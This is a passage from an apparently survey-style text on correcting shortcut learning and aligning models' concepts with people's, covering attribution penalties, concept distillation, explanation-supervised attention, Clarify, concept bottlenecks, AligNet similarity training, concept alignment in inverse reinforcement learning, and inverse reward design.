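Schramowski and colleagues also tried the method on a real problem, detecting a fungal disease in discs of sugar beet leaf. A network trained on images with many bands of light was 99% accurate, which seemed too good because only about half the infected samples had visible symptoms. The attribution maps showed that the network was using the agar gel around the leaves. Corrections lowered its accuracy to 95% on the original images but made it much less dependent on the gel:

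| Test images | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 95% |
| Gel replaced by its average colour | 81% | 87% |
| Gel replaced by the average colour of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

A loss of accuracy on familiar images is expected, because the gel did predict the label there. The same happened with photographs of horses, many of which had a source tag in the corner. Correcting the model stopped it from relying on the tag but lowered its overall accuracy from 78% to 73%. Someone who judged the models only on held-out data would have kept the uncorrected one.

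After correction, some decisions on ordinary colour images of the leaves still depended on the background. Attribution maps only estimate a model's reasons, and later studies found that models with better maps do not reliably generalise better.

### From pixels to concepts

Marking part of a picture helps only if the misleading feature occupies a different place from the real one. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) illustrates this with coloured handwritten digits. Each digit had its own colour in training, and the colours were mixed up in the test. A simple network scored 100% on the training pictures and 23% on the test pictures. When it mistook a zero for a nine, the attribution map highlighted the zero, as a person would want. But the network had used the zero's colour instead of its shape, and a person can't mark the colour without also marking the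 digit.

Stammer and colleagues therefore split the model in two. One part turns a scene into a table of objects, with columns for shape, size, material and colour, and the other predicts the answer from the table. A person can mark the colour column as irrelevant, and the gradient penalty then applies to table entries instead of pixels. The correction can cover a single picture, a class or the whole dataset, so one rule, such as "never focus on the color", can replace thousands of marked images. They tested this on scenes where the correct answer depended on a large cube but all the training cubes were grey, and found that such corrections could stop the model from relying on the grey.

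This design needs a model that can already separate objects and name their properties. Gupta, Saini and Narayanan, in *Concept Distillation*, correct an ordinary network instead. They first collect pictures that show a concept, such as patches of colour, and others that do not. They pass both sets through the network and find the boundary that best separates them in one layer's representation, the internal numbers by which the network encodes an input. The direction at right angles to this boundary, v, stands for the concept. They then train the network further with an added loss

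L_C = |cos(∇L, v)|

where ∇L is the direction in which a change to that layer's numbers would raise the loss fastest. L_C is zero when the two directions are at right angles, and a small change in colour then has almost no effect on the loss. The person supplies 50 to 150 example pictures and marks nothing.

Because the biased network may itself confuse colour with digit, Gupta and colleagues find the concept's direction in a larger network, DINO, which learned from a great many unlabelled images. They then translate that direction into the smaller network's representation. This is the "distillation" of the title. The table shows test accuracy on digits with three kinds of misleading feature:

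| Misleading feature | No correction | Pixel penalty | Concept loss | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey square in a corner | 52.8% | 99.0% | 98.6% | 99.0% |
| Colour of the digit | 0.1% | 0.1% | 41.8% | 50.9% |
| Texture of the digit | 11.2% | 11.4% | 48.8% | 56.6% |

The pixel penalty works when the misleading feature is separate from the digit, but has almost no effect when the feature covers it. Correcting the concept helps in all three cases, though the model still gets nearly half the coloured and textured digits wrong. The direction that represents "colour" in the network evidently captures only some of the colour information the network uses.

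Shortcuts from the larger network's own training can also carry over to the model being corrected, as they can with automatic concept labels. Gupta and colleagues replaced DINO with a small network that they had trained on partly biased digits. Accuracy fell from 40% when 5% of that network's training data was biased to 23% when 90% was, below the 27% they achieved with no second network.

They also tried correcting for age, a concept that nobody could mark in pixels. In the training photographs of faces, the women were young and the men old, and the test photographs reversed this. The correction raised accuracy at telling men from women from 57% to 63%, a modest gain on a task where guessing scores about 50%.

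### Corrections in words

People usually give reasons in words, and researchers have collected large numbers of written explanations for language tasks. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Models often learn shortcuts from the way annotators wrote the second sentence. *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Stacey, Belinkov and Rei, 2021) used explanations to direct a model towards the words that matter. For "Wet brown dog swims towards camera" and "A dog is sleeping in his bed", an annotator had explained that a dog cannot sleep while it swims, which identifies "dog", "sleeping" and "swims" as the important words.

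Their model was BERT, an early language model. Like its successors, it uses attention, a set of weights that determine how much each word contributes to the next step of the calculation. Stacey and colleagues set a target weight dᵢ for each word by dividing the total equally among the words in the explanation and giving the rest zero. They then trained the model to minimise

Loss = (loss on the answers) + (λ/H) Σₕ Σᵢ (aₕᵢ − dᵢ)²

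where aₕᵢ is the weight that attention unit h gives to word i, and H is the number of units they trained this way. Three units in the last layer worked best. The model used explanations only in training, on about 550,000 sentence pairs, and the results are averages over 25 runs:

| Test | BERT | With explanations | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kind of sentence pair (SNLI) | 89.77% | 90.17% | +0.40 |
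| Hard pairs from the same source | 79.36% | 80.15% | +0.79 |
| Other sources (MNLI, mismatched) | 72.52% | 73.36% | +0.84 |
| Other sources (MNLI, matched) | 72.28% | 73.19% | +0.91 |
| Pairs designed to defeat simple rules about sentence structure (HANS) | 56.83% | 58.42% | +1.59 |
| Pairs that people wrote to be difficult for models (ANLI) | 31.81% | 31.41% | −0.40 |

The gains are small, but they are larger on unfamiliar pairs than on familiar ones, as expected if explanations discourage shortcuts. The largest is on HANS, where guessing scores 50%, and it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Still, most earlier attempts to train on these explanations did not improve results on unfamiliar pairs. When Stacey and colleagues used BERT to rerun one that generated explanations before answering, it gained 1.02 points on familiar pairs but lost 0.85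 on MNLI.

They also shuffled the target weights among the words, so that the model was trained in the same way but to attend to arbitrary words. That model did worse than plain BERT on both SNLI and MNLI, so the benefit came from the choice of words and not just from constraining attention. With a stronger model, DeBERTa, the gain on familiar pairs shrank from 0.4 points to 0.1, which suggests that better models benefit less from this kind of training.

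Clarify, the system by Lee and colleagues, needs much less from the user, only a short phrase about the model as a whole. A web page shows pictures of one class, with the ones the model got right on one side and its errors on the other. The user completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___ in it." CLIP then scores how similar each picture is to the phrase. The page shows how well the phrase separates errors from correct answers, so the user can try another.

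To retrain the model, the system splits the training pictures of that class into those that match the phrase and those that don't. It then minimises whichever of the two groups' average losses is larger:

max(L(matching), L(not matching))

A model that relies on water to recognise waterbirds has a high loss on waterbirds in forests, so training concentrates on those pictures. This method resembles that of Sagawa and colleagues, but it uses a single phrase instead of a group label for every picture.

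Lee and colleagues recruited 26 non-experts, who spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each dataset. The figures for Clarify use each person's most successful phrase:

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | Celebrity hair colour, worst group | Celebrity hair colour, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.4% | 96.0% | 31.1% | 95.4% |
| Ordinary training, balanced classes | 48.6% | 95.2% | 65.8% | 93.4% |
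| Clarify, mean of 26 people | 69.8% | 84.1% | 83.7% | 93.2% |
| Clarify, best person | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 92.9% |
| Group label for every picture | 81.3% | 88.1% | 89.2% | 91.8% |

On the celebrity photographs, a few minutes of a typical person's time gave most of the benefit of complete group labels. The bird result is less impressive, because the worst group gained 6.4 points while the average fell by 11.9. Choosing each person's best phrase afterwards also makes the method look better than it is. Many people wrote "forest" or "men", but others wrote "eyes", "smiles" or "a bird with no head".

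The researchers themselves used Clarify on ImageNet, a large and much-studied collection of photographs, and found 31 groups of images on which a standard model did badly. For example, the model recognised sliding doors in buildings but none of those on cars. Retraining raised average accuracy on the difficult groups from 21.1% to 28.7% and lowered overall accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. A fully automatic method did worse in their comparison on several ImageNet classes. It often suggested words related to the class, such as "goat" for bighorn sheep, and retraining with its suggestions slightly lowered accuracy on the groups it had found.

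Clarify can only correct a failure that somebody can see and describe briefly, and that CLIP can detect. Lee and colleagues expect difficulty with medical images for this reason. The system also needs images that break the misleading pattern, such as waterbirds on land. If every waterbird were on water, users would have no failures to compare and retraining would have no images to emphasise. The gradient penalty could still use an annotation marking the water as irrelevant.

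### Deleting unwanted concepts

A concept bottleneck seems to make a model easy to correct, since a person can read a bird classifier's list of concepts and delete "beach".

*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* reports what happened in a test of this kind using photographs from a collection called MetaShift. The models had to distinguish beds, aeroplanes, cars, cows and keyboards. Most of the beds in the training pictures had cats on them, and the test pictures had dogs instead. The researchers compared a bottleneck that adds up weighted concept scores with one that first passes each score through a curve, so that a concept's effect can level off. They then set the contribution of "cat" to zero, without retraining:

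| Model | Beds, before | Beds, after | All classes, before | All classes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 78% | 0% | 90.6% | 76.4% |
| Non-linear | 87% | 82% | 91.2% | 91.2% |

The linear model recognised 78% of the test beds, which had dogs on them, so it could not have relied entirely on the cat shortcut, contrary to the researchers' conclusion. The "cat" score probably also responded to dogs, or to the bedrooms in which people photograph pets. If so, deleting it removed useful evidence along with the shortcut, and a concept's name is an unreliable guide to what deleting it removes from a model.

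The other concepts may still have contained information about beds, even though the model scored zero without "cat". The model picks the class with the highest total. Suppose, with invented figures, that a typical bed scores 3 for "bed", with 2 of that coming from "cat", and 1.5 for the next class. Without "cat", its score for "bed" falls to 1 and the model picks the other class every time, even if the remaining concepts still separate beds from everything else. Because "cat" had worked so well in training, training did little to increase the weight on those concepts. The beds were also an extreme case. Across six such tests, deleting the misleading concept lowered the linear model's average accuracy from 85.0% to 78.1%, and the non-linear model's from 84.8% to 83.1%.

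On the waterbird pictures, deleting the non-linear model's background concepts raised its accuracy on landbirds over water from 58% to 98% but lowered its accuracy on waterbirds over water from 89% to 36%, because the model had simply become more likely to answer "landbird". Retraining on the bird concepts alone, which had raised worst-group performance, kept accuracy on waterbirds over water at 83%. Deleting any concept without retraining can skew a model's predictions in this way, and the same risk applies when researchers remove concept directions from language models.

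Retraining can also restore a shortcut that people have removed, because the training pictures still contain it. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, asked six people to remove unwanted concepts from bird classifiers. One classifier used CLIP to score concepts named in words. After its users removed concepts such as "beach", "lake" and "forest", ordinary retraining led it to use "water" and "bamboo" instead.

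Their solution uses the deleted concepts to find the pictures that need more weight. They take the scores for those concepts in every training picture and estimate how common each combination of scores and label is. They compare that with how common it would be if the labels were shuffled at random, and the ratio gives the picture's weight:

weight = frequency with shuffled labels / actual frequency

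Of the 1,000 photographs of cows and camels, 475 show cows on grass. After shuffling there would be 250, so each gets a weight of 250/475, or about 0.53. The 25 photographs of cows on sand each get a weight of 10. Each group then counts as 250 photographs, and the background no longer predicts the animal. Since a few heavily weighted pictures can make training unstable, Enouen and Galhotra also blend images of the unwanted concepts into the typical pictures, for instance by adding bamboo to a picture of a waterbird on water.

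They tested the CLIP-based classifier and another whose concepts are small patches of the training images. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the bird pictures:

| Treatment | Concepts named in words | Concepts as image patches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8% | 71.9% |
| Removal only | 13.9% | 74.4% |
| Removal and ordinary retraining | 33.2% | 72.5% |
| Removal, reweighting and blended images | 51.9% | 79.4% |

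Removal alone hurt performance when the model had only 10 to 30 concepts and helped slightly when it had 100 to 200, presumably because the larger set left the model more concepts to use. The full method outperformed removal alone and ordinary retraining for both classifiers, though results for the CLIP-based classifier varied widely between sessions, with a standard deviation of 16 points.

In this method, a person only answers yes or no for each concept on the list. When Enouen and Galhotra had a language model make those judgements for the CLIP-based classifier, worst-group accuracy on the birds reached 58.3%, at least as good as with the six people. Either way, the method can only correct for concepts the classifier already has, so a shortcut missing from the list is never labelled or weighted.

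## Matching a model's sense of similarity to people's

Concept labels and explanation feedback require someone to name a concept or point out a mistake, but people can often compare things without doing either. Most people shown a fox, a starfish and a cat pick the starfish as the odd one out, without having to list what foxes and cats have in common. A model trained on many such comparisons could learn which differences matter to people, including some that nobody would think to list as concepts.

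Comparisons also contain information that ordinary labels leave out. A classifier that has to tell cats, foxes and starfish apart gets the same score whether it represents foxes as similar to cats or to starfish. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) found in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* that vision models represent narrow relationships, such as those between breeds of dog, fairly well. The models are much less consistent about broad ones, such as dogs and fish both being animals. One standard classifier represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because the pictures shared textures, colours or backgrounds.

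Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems treat the same things as similar. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) surveys research on it. A common way to measure it is to tabulate how similar people find each pair of objects, make the same table from a model's representations, and correlate how the two tables rank the pairs. In 2023, Sucholutsky and Griffiths proposed a theory of why alignment with people should help a model learn from a few examples.

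### The odd-one-out task

The example of the fox, starfish and cat comes from *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025). Most of the vision models it describes choose the cat, because they rely more on superficial features such as background colour and texture.

A model's choice follows from its representations, which are lists of several hundred numbers or more. The similarity S of two images is the dot product of their lists, which means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results. The model treats the pair with the highest similarity as belonging together, and the remaining image is the odd one out. If all the lists have the same overall magnitude, this is also the pair with the smallest distance between them. To train on people's choices, researchers turn the three similarities into probabilities:

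P(i and j belong together) = exp(Sᵢⱼ) / (exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ))

The loss is the average of −log P over all the pairs that people left together, so it is low when the model gives those pairs high probabilities.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a representation has just two numbers, one for how mammal-like the subject looks and one for how sandy the background is. The fox is (1, 2), the starfish (0, 2) and the cat (2, 0). The fox and starfish then have a similarity of 1 × 0 + 2 × 2 = 4, and the model picks the cat as the odd one out. People pick the starfish, so the loss is −log 0.117, or about 2.14. Now multiply the first number by 1.5 and the second by 0.5 in every image:

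| | Fox and starfish | Fox and cat | Starfish and cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity before | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Probability before | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| Similarity after | 1 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Probability after | 3% | 96% | 1% |

The model's similarity judgement now matches people's, and the loss falls to 0.04. The same adjustment also changes how the model compares every other pair of images, so a few human judgements can have wide effects.

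The main source of human judgements is THINGS, a collection of 4.7 million odd-one-out choices by 12,340 people. It covers 1,854 objects with one photograph of each. Those objects can form about a billion triplets, so people have judged roughly one in 225.

A single choice doesn't show whether the person hesitated or whether others would have chosen differently. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson and colleagues, 2019) had already made use of such disagreement in ordinary classification. It used soft labels, which spread the target over several answers in proportion to how many people gave each one. If 70% of people call a blurry picture a cat and 30% call it a dog, the model learns to predict 70% cat and 30% dog.

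Muttenthaler and colleagues estimated soft labels for the THINGS triplets. They fitted a statistical model that gives each object a range of possible positions instead of a single one, drew 50 sets of positions from it, and averaged the resulting choices. If p is the estimated human probability for a pair and q the model's, the loss for a triplet becomes

Σ p log(p/q)

summed over the three pairs. It is zero when the model is exactly as uncertain as people are.

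### How AligNet works

THINGS has too few images for training a large vision model directly. Lampinen and Greff report that powerful models quickly overfit to them and forget many of their earlier skills. AligNet, the method of Muttenthaler and colleagues, gets round this by training one model to imitate people and using it to judge far more images:

1. The researchers start with SigLIP-So400m, a model trained on images paired with text, and leave its own numbers unchanged. They add a small adapter that turns each representation x into Wx + b, and fit W and b to the soft labels from THINGS. A penalty keeps W close to a simple rescaling, so that images the model already represented as similar stay similar. The result is the "teacher".
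2. They take about 1.28 million photographs from ImageNet and sort the teacher's representations of them into 500 clusters. To make a triplet, they draw two images at random from one cluster and one from another. The teacher provides the three probabilities for each of 10 million such triplets.
3. They train other vision models, the "students", to reproduce those probabilities. All of a student's numbers can change, but a second penalty discourages them from moving far from their starting values.

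People judged none of the triplets that the student models learn from. The adapter raised the teacher model's agreement with people's choices in the THINGS dataset from 44.2% to 61.7%. Random guessing would score 33.3%, and because people disagree with each other, no model can score above about 66.7%.

### Agreement with people

AligNet made every student agree more with people. A longer version of the paper, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), compares it with two simpler treatments. One trains students on a teacher without the adapter, so no human judgements are involved. The other fits an adapter to the student and changes nothing else. The table shows agreement with THINGS choices for three students:

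| Student | Before | Teacher without human judgements | Adapter only | AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (trained on ImageNet labels) | 34.9% | 47.5% | 45.5% | 60.5% |
| DINOv2 (trained on unlabelled images) | 51.2% | 49.5% | 60.5% | 62.1% |
| SigLIP (trained on images and text) | 43.2% | 46.4% | 61.5% | 62.5% |

The human judgements clearly matter. For DINOv2 and SigLIP, a simple adapter works nearly as well as the full method, which suggests that these models already contained the relevant information but weighted it wrongly. ViT-B needed deeper changes.

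High agreement on THINGS is unsurprising, since the teacher learned from it, but the gains also appeared on judgements not used in training. In one such dataset, people arranged pictures on a screen so that similar ones were close together, and ViT-B's correlation with their arrangements rose from 0.05 to 0.66.

Muttenthaler and colleagues also collected a new set of judgements, Levels, from 473 people. The models' agreement with the majority choice improved most on triplets from three different categories, rising from 35–57% to 66–69%. Individual people agreed with the majority of the others less often, 61.9% of the time, because they have quirks that a model predicting the typical answer avoids. On triplets from a single category, AligNet students scored 59–63%, and the best original model had already reached 63%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large multimodal model from 2025, scored 61.3% on both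 kinds of triplet.

The students also became uncertain about the triplets that people found hard. On triplets from three categories, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times rose from between −0.01 and 0.18 to between 0.33 and 0.38.

To find out what the human judgements had added, Muttenthaler and colleagues compared two versions of ViT-B, one trained with AligNet and one trained on the teacher without human judgements. They selected 200 pairs of images on which the two models disagreed most and asked 49 people how similar the contents were. The ratings correlated at 0.64 with the AligNet model's similarities and at −0.12 with the other model's. The other model seemed to rely more on superficial differences, such as whether a picture was in colour or black and white.

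### Accuracy on unfamiliar pictures

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested whether agreement with people also improves accuracy, since it would otherwise be of limited practical use. They kept each model's representations fixed and trained a simple linear classifier on them.

The classifier first received one labelled picture per class. Across four models and ten image collections, AligNet improved accuracy in 32 of 40 cases, and accuracy fell slightly in the other eight. DINOv2's accuracy on one set of pet photographs rose 2.7-fold.

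Students trained on the teacher without human judgements improved nearly as much as those trained with them, and Muttenthaler and colleagues attribute the few-shot gains "in large part" to the teacher model and the training method. The human judgements added a small but statistically significant improvement. The choice of triplets mattered more. Triplets drawn at random worked substantially worse than those with two images from one cluster and one from another. Grouping images by ImageNet class label instead of by cluster worked equally well.

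For distribution shift, the main test was BREEDS, a set of four benchmarks in which the training and test pictures show different kinds of the same thing. A classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and then have to recognise poodles and German shepherds. AligNet improved every model on all four:

| Benchmark | Result with AligNet |
|---|---|
| Entity-13 | All models improved, and ViT-B's accuracy more than doubled |
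| Entity-30 | All models improved, and some students overtook the teacher |
| Living-17 | All models improved |
| Nonliving-26 | All models improved |

The models that started with the lowest accuracy gained the most. Even the teacher's original model improved when trained on the AligNet data. Muttenthaler and colleagues take this, and the fact that students overtook the teacher, as suggestive evidence that the human judgements contribute more to the BREEDS results than the teacher model does. But they report no BREEDS results for students trained without those judgements, and such students might have improved too.

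BREEDS is also a less demanding test of unfamiliar inputs than it appears, because its pictures come from ImageNet. The Entity-13 test set has 167,592 pictures, more than ImageNet has outside its training collection, so it must include some that AligNet also used. The poodles are new to the linear classifier, but the underlying model has probably already learned from AligNet that poodles resemble Dalmatians. The results show that similarity judgements can organise pictures into useful broad categories, but provide weaker evidence about kinds of pictures the model has never encountered.

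Other tests used variations on ImageNet. The average gain was much larger for some changes than for others:

| Test | What is different | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Ordinary photographs that models tend to misclassify | 5.6 |
| ImageNet-C | Noise, blur and similar damage | 1.8 |
| ImageNet-R | Sketches, sculptures and other renditions | 1.4 |

In the main comparison, the largest gain on ImageNet-A was 9.5 points, for a model trained to write captions. The SigLIP models became slightly worse on damaged pictures and renditions. For SigLIP 2, a newer and stronger model, the effect on the ImageNet variations was "negligible or even detrimental", although the model still improved on most of the few-shot and BREEDS tests. Stronger models seem to benefit less, as with the written explanations that Stacey and colleagues used for language models. Here too the researchers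 report no results for students trained without human judgements, so how much of the ImageNet-A gain came from those judgements is unknown.

None of these tests isolates the effect of a misleading background the way TravelingBirds does. Moving lizards closer to other animals and further from plants in a model's representation should make it rely less on foliage, but showing this would require pictures that change the usual pairing of animal and background.

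### Similarity depends on context

AligNet gives each pair of images one fixed similarity, but people's judgements depend on what they are comparing the images for. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. The odd one out could be the dog, because the other two are vehicles, or the canoe, because the other two pictures contain animals. When the context was a picture of a deer, people chose the canoe.

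Born and colleagues used an existing dataset in which people saw one central image and picked the two most similar to it from eight others. Each answer gives six triplets, because the two chosen images can be combined with any of the six that were left. The researchers then trained a small network to turn the central image, c, into a table of weights, A_c, for comparing the others:

similarity of i and j, given c = xᵢᵀ A_c xⱼ

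In the earlier example, a picture of a beach might increase the weight on sandy backgrounds and make the fox and starfish similar again. Including context improved odd-one-out accuracy by up to 15% over a version without it, and also helped models already trained with AligNet. The study measured agreement with people and did not test accuracy under distribution shift.

Other work also focuses on agreement with people. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compared nine AligNet models with their originals. The AligNet models predicted people's odd-one-out choices better, with 57.9% accuracy against 48.0%, and were slightly better at predicting activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) extends training on odd-one-out judgements to language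 models that also accept images, and reports that their representations became more similar to brain activity in all four people studied.

### What similarity judgements cannot teach

Similarity judgements are a poor way to correct a specific error. A person who picks the starfish doesn't say why, and a model can fit that choice in several ways. In the two-number example, ignoring the background completely would also lead the model to pick the starfish, with a probability of 79%. Many more triplets narrow the possibilities, but none directly instructs the model to ignore sand. A radiologist who notices that a model relies on a metal token could use the method of Ross and colleagues to mark the token as irrelevant. With similarity judgements, they would have to find or create enough comparisons in which X-rays with and without the token belong together, and the model might still not learn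 to ignore it.

Similarity judgements also can't teach a model concepts that people didn't use in making them. People comparing everyday objects never have to consider bone spurs, so their choices contain no information about how to recognise one. Even among everyday objects, AligNet improved agreement with separate sets of similarity ratings for animals and cars but made no clear difference for fruit, furniture or vegetables. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that THINGS contains too few examples of those three categories.

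THINGS has only one photograph of each object, so its contributors never compared a cow on a beach with a cow in a field. AligNet's generated triplets can include that comparison, but the teacher model supplies the answer. The student models can therefore learn any shortcut that the adapter did not remove, just as models can learn shortcuts from automatic concept labels.

Collecting judgements of the same objects in different settings would help with backgrounds, but not with disagreement about what counts as similar. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that representations may vary between individuals and cultures, and that human judgements contain flaws and contradictions. The AligNet student models learn from a single teacher model fitted to everyone's pooled answers, so they learn a typical view, including any mistakes most people share.

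## Learning the concepts behind a person's goals and instructions

An agent has to work out what people want as well as what is in front of it. People express what they want through instructions, demonstrations and written rewards, but leave most of their assumptions unstated. An agent whose concepts differ from its users' can follow an instruction exactly and still do something they would never have agreed to.

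Kaj Sotala's blog series *Concept Safety* (2015) discusses the rule that an AI system must stay inside a particular box. The box is hard to define rigorously, and a system that learned the rule from feedback might generalise from it differently than a person would. Sotala's workshop paper of the same year makes a similar point about fuzzy ideas such as well-being and rights, according to the abstract in *New paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

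Sotala hoped that human concepts might be fairly easy to reproduce. There may be one best way to organise a given body of data for a given task, which people and machines would both tend to find, and the brain may form its concepts by a few simple rules that engineers could copy. But even a shared concept can fail to cover a situation that people hadn't considered. Before aeroplanes, nobody had to decide how far upwards a plot of land extends. Courts and legislators eventually limited ownership to a certain height, and Sotala guessed that they did so based on what people already valued. A plane high overhead does a landowner little harm, and no pilot could ask permission from everyone below.

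### Why concepts might have to come first

Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that AI systems need to share human concepts before they can be aligned with human values, which are the focus of most discussion of AI alignment. In one of their examples, an adult and a young child divide some juice. Young children think that a tall, thin glass holds more than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. The adult and child can both want equal shares and still disagree about whether they have them, because the child has no concept of volume.

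Two speakers can use the same word for different concepts. Rane and colleagues borrow an argument from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a linguist hears someone say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean a rabbit, a part of a rabbit or a stage in a rabbit's life, and all of these fit whatever the linguist sees the speaker do. Labelled examples underdetermine a concept in the same way. Learning concepts may not come before learning values as neatly as Rane and colleagues suggest, since people's concepts also depend partly on what they value. Their argument still implies that an agent that ignores a person's concepts should get that person's values wrong, which researchers can test.

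### Inferring concepts and values together

Inverse reinforcement learning is a standard way to infer what someone wants from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer supplies a reward and the agent learns behaviour that maximises it. Inverse reinforcement learning instead starts with observed behaviour and infers the reward that best explains it. In the Bayesian form, the probability of a candidate reward R, given the path ζ that the person took, is P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) × P(R). P(R) is how plausible the reward was beforehand, and P(ζ | R) is the probability that someone pursuing it would have taken that path. An inferred reward can carry over to situations where copying the person's movements would be useless. For example, a system that learns from someone's meals at home that they dislike spinach can predict that they will probably avoid it in a restaurant too.

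To calculate P(ζ | R), the observer normally assumes that the person knows what each action would lead to. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, drop that assumption. They give the person a "construal", a possibly simplified picture T̃ of how the world works, and infer it along with the reward:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

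Their example is Alice, who wants coffee and can go to a bakery or a fast-food restaurant. Sometimes the bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building, and she may not know that the building is unlocked. Suppose an observer watches three trips. On two of them the bakery is in the courtyard and Alice goes to the fast-food restaurant. On the third she can walk straight to either, and she goes to the bakery. Suppose also, with invented figures, that she picks her favourite 95% of the time when she thinks she can reach both:

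| What Alice prefers | Does she know the building is unlocked? | Probability of the three trips |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.002 |
| Bakery | No | 1 × 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 |
| Fast food | Yes | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.045 |
| Fast food | No | 1 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.05 |

An observer who assumes that Alice knows about the building compares only the two "yes" rows and concludes with 95% confidence that she prefers fast food. If the observer instead starts by treating all four rows as equally likely, the same trips make it 91% likely that she prefers the bakery. More trips of the first kind would make the mistaken observer more confident that she prefers fast food.

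Rane and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how much performance an agent can lose by ignoring the construal:

γ × R_max × Δ / (1 − γ)²

Here R_max is the largest reward, γ is the weight given to each step relative to the one before, and Δ is the greatest mismatch between what an action does and what the person thinks it does. The limit is very loose in cases like Alice's. For a passage she wrongly thinks is locked, Δ is at its maximum of 2, so with γ = 0.9 the formula gives 180 × R_max, although no two ways of acting can differ by more than 20 × R_max. The limit allows for a serious error but does not show that one occurs.

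Rane and colleagues simulated a walker in three small mazes containing blocks with pale notches, which the walker could pass through but might not notice. They compared inferring only the walker's rewards with inferring its rewards and concepts together. When the walker noticed the notches, both methods worked equally well. When it overlooked them and could reach its preferred goal in only one of the three mazes, the reward-only method confidently picked the wrong goal, while the joint method picked the right one.

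They then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked which goal each walker preferred. In the hard case, 70% answered correctly, and in the other three, 98% or 99% did. Across the four cases, people's answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint method's and at 0.76 with the reward-only method's, though four data points are few for a correlation. The instructions had told participants that some walkers might not be paying attention to the notches. The experiment therefore shows that people can use this possibility once they know about it, but it is weaker evidence about whether they would think of it unprompted.

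The joint method had the same kind of help, because the researchers had programmed in the two construals it chose between. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that real settings have countless more features on which people's pictures of the world could differ. An agent would need a source of plausible construals, and common-sense knowledge is the obvious one.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

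Designers often write an agent's reward themselves and can only test it in situations they have thought of. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the agent treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in those situations, rather than as a definition of what to do everywhere.

In their example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her reward works well on the training map, which has no lava because she never considered it. When the robot later encounters lava, it follows the reward as written and drives straight through, because the reward has no penalty for lava.

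The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour on the map they have in mind. If w is a candidate for the reward the designer really wanted, the probability that she would write the reward w̃ is

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β × w · φ̃)

where φ̃ lists how much of each kind of ground the robot covers on the training map when it follows w̃, and β is how good a designer she is. The product w · φ̃ adds up what she would really have thought of that behaviour. With no lava on the training map, the lava entry in φ̃ is zero whatever she writes. The lava weight in w is multiplied by zero and drops out, so her written reward gives no evidence about lava, and the robot should remain as uncertain about it as it was at the start.

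Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each step costs 1 and that the robot considers three equally likely weights for lava. A straight route takes six steps, one of them over lava, and a detour takes ten:

| Weight for lava | Straight route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −16 | −10 |
| 0 | −6 | −10 |
| +10 | +4 | −10 |
| Average | −6 | −10 |
| Worst case | −16 | −10 |

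A robot that maximises the average reward still takes the straight route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the route whose worst-case reward is highest, which is the detour.

They tested this on new maps on which 5% of the cells were lava. The robot reliably avoided lava when it could identify each kind of ground directly, whereas a robot that took the reward literally did not. In another test, two sensors gave matching readings for every cell in training, but on the new maps lava registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. A reward based on either sensor would have worked in training, so the first robot relied on neither alone and headed for a cell that registered as the target on both. In the cow example, this would mean treating both the shape rule and the background rule as possible and looking for an action that is acceptable under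 both.

In a harder version, the robot received 50 raw measurements per cell and had no indicator for lava. It still avoided lava when the designer based the reward on the raw measurements. Both this robot and the literal one did worse when she based the reward on a classifier trained to recognise only dirt, grass and the target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as the target. The other robot did worse because it was harder to infer what the designer wanted from the classifier's output than from the raw measurements.

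This robot learns only that its instructions do not cover lava, not that lava is dangerous, so it would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to the designer to be important. Their version also needs the reward to be a weighted sum of features, and some such sum must come close to what the designer wanted. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, requires only that Bayesian inference over the possible rewards be feasible.

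### Clues in the surroundings

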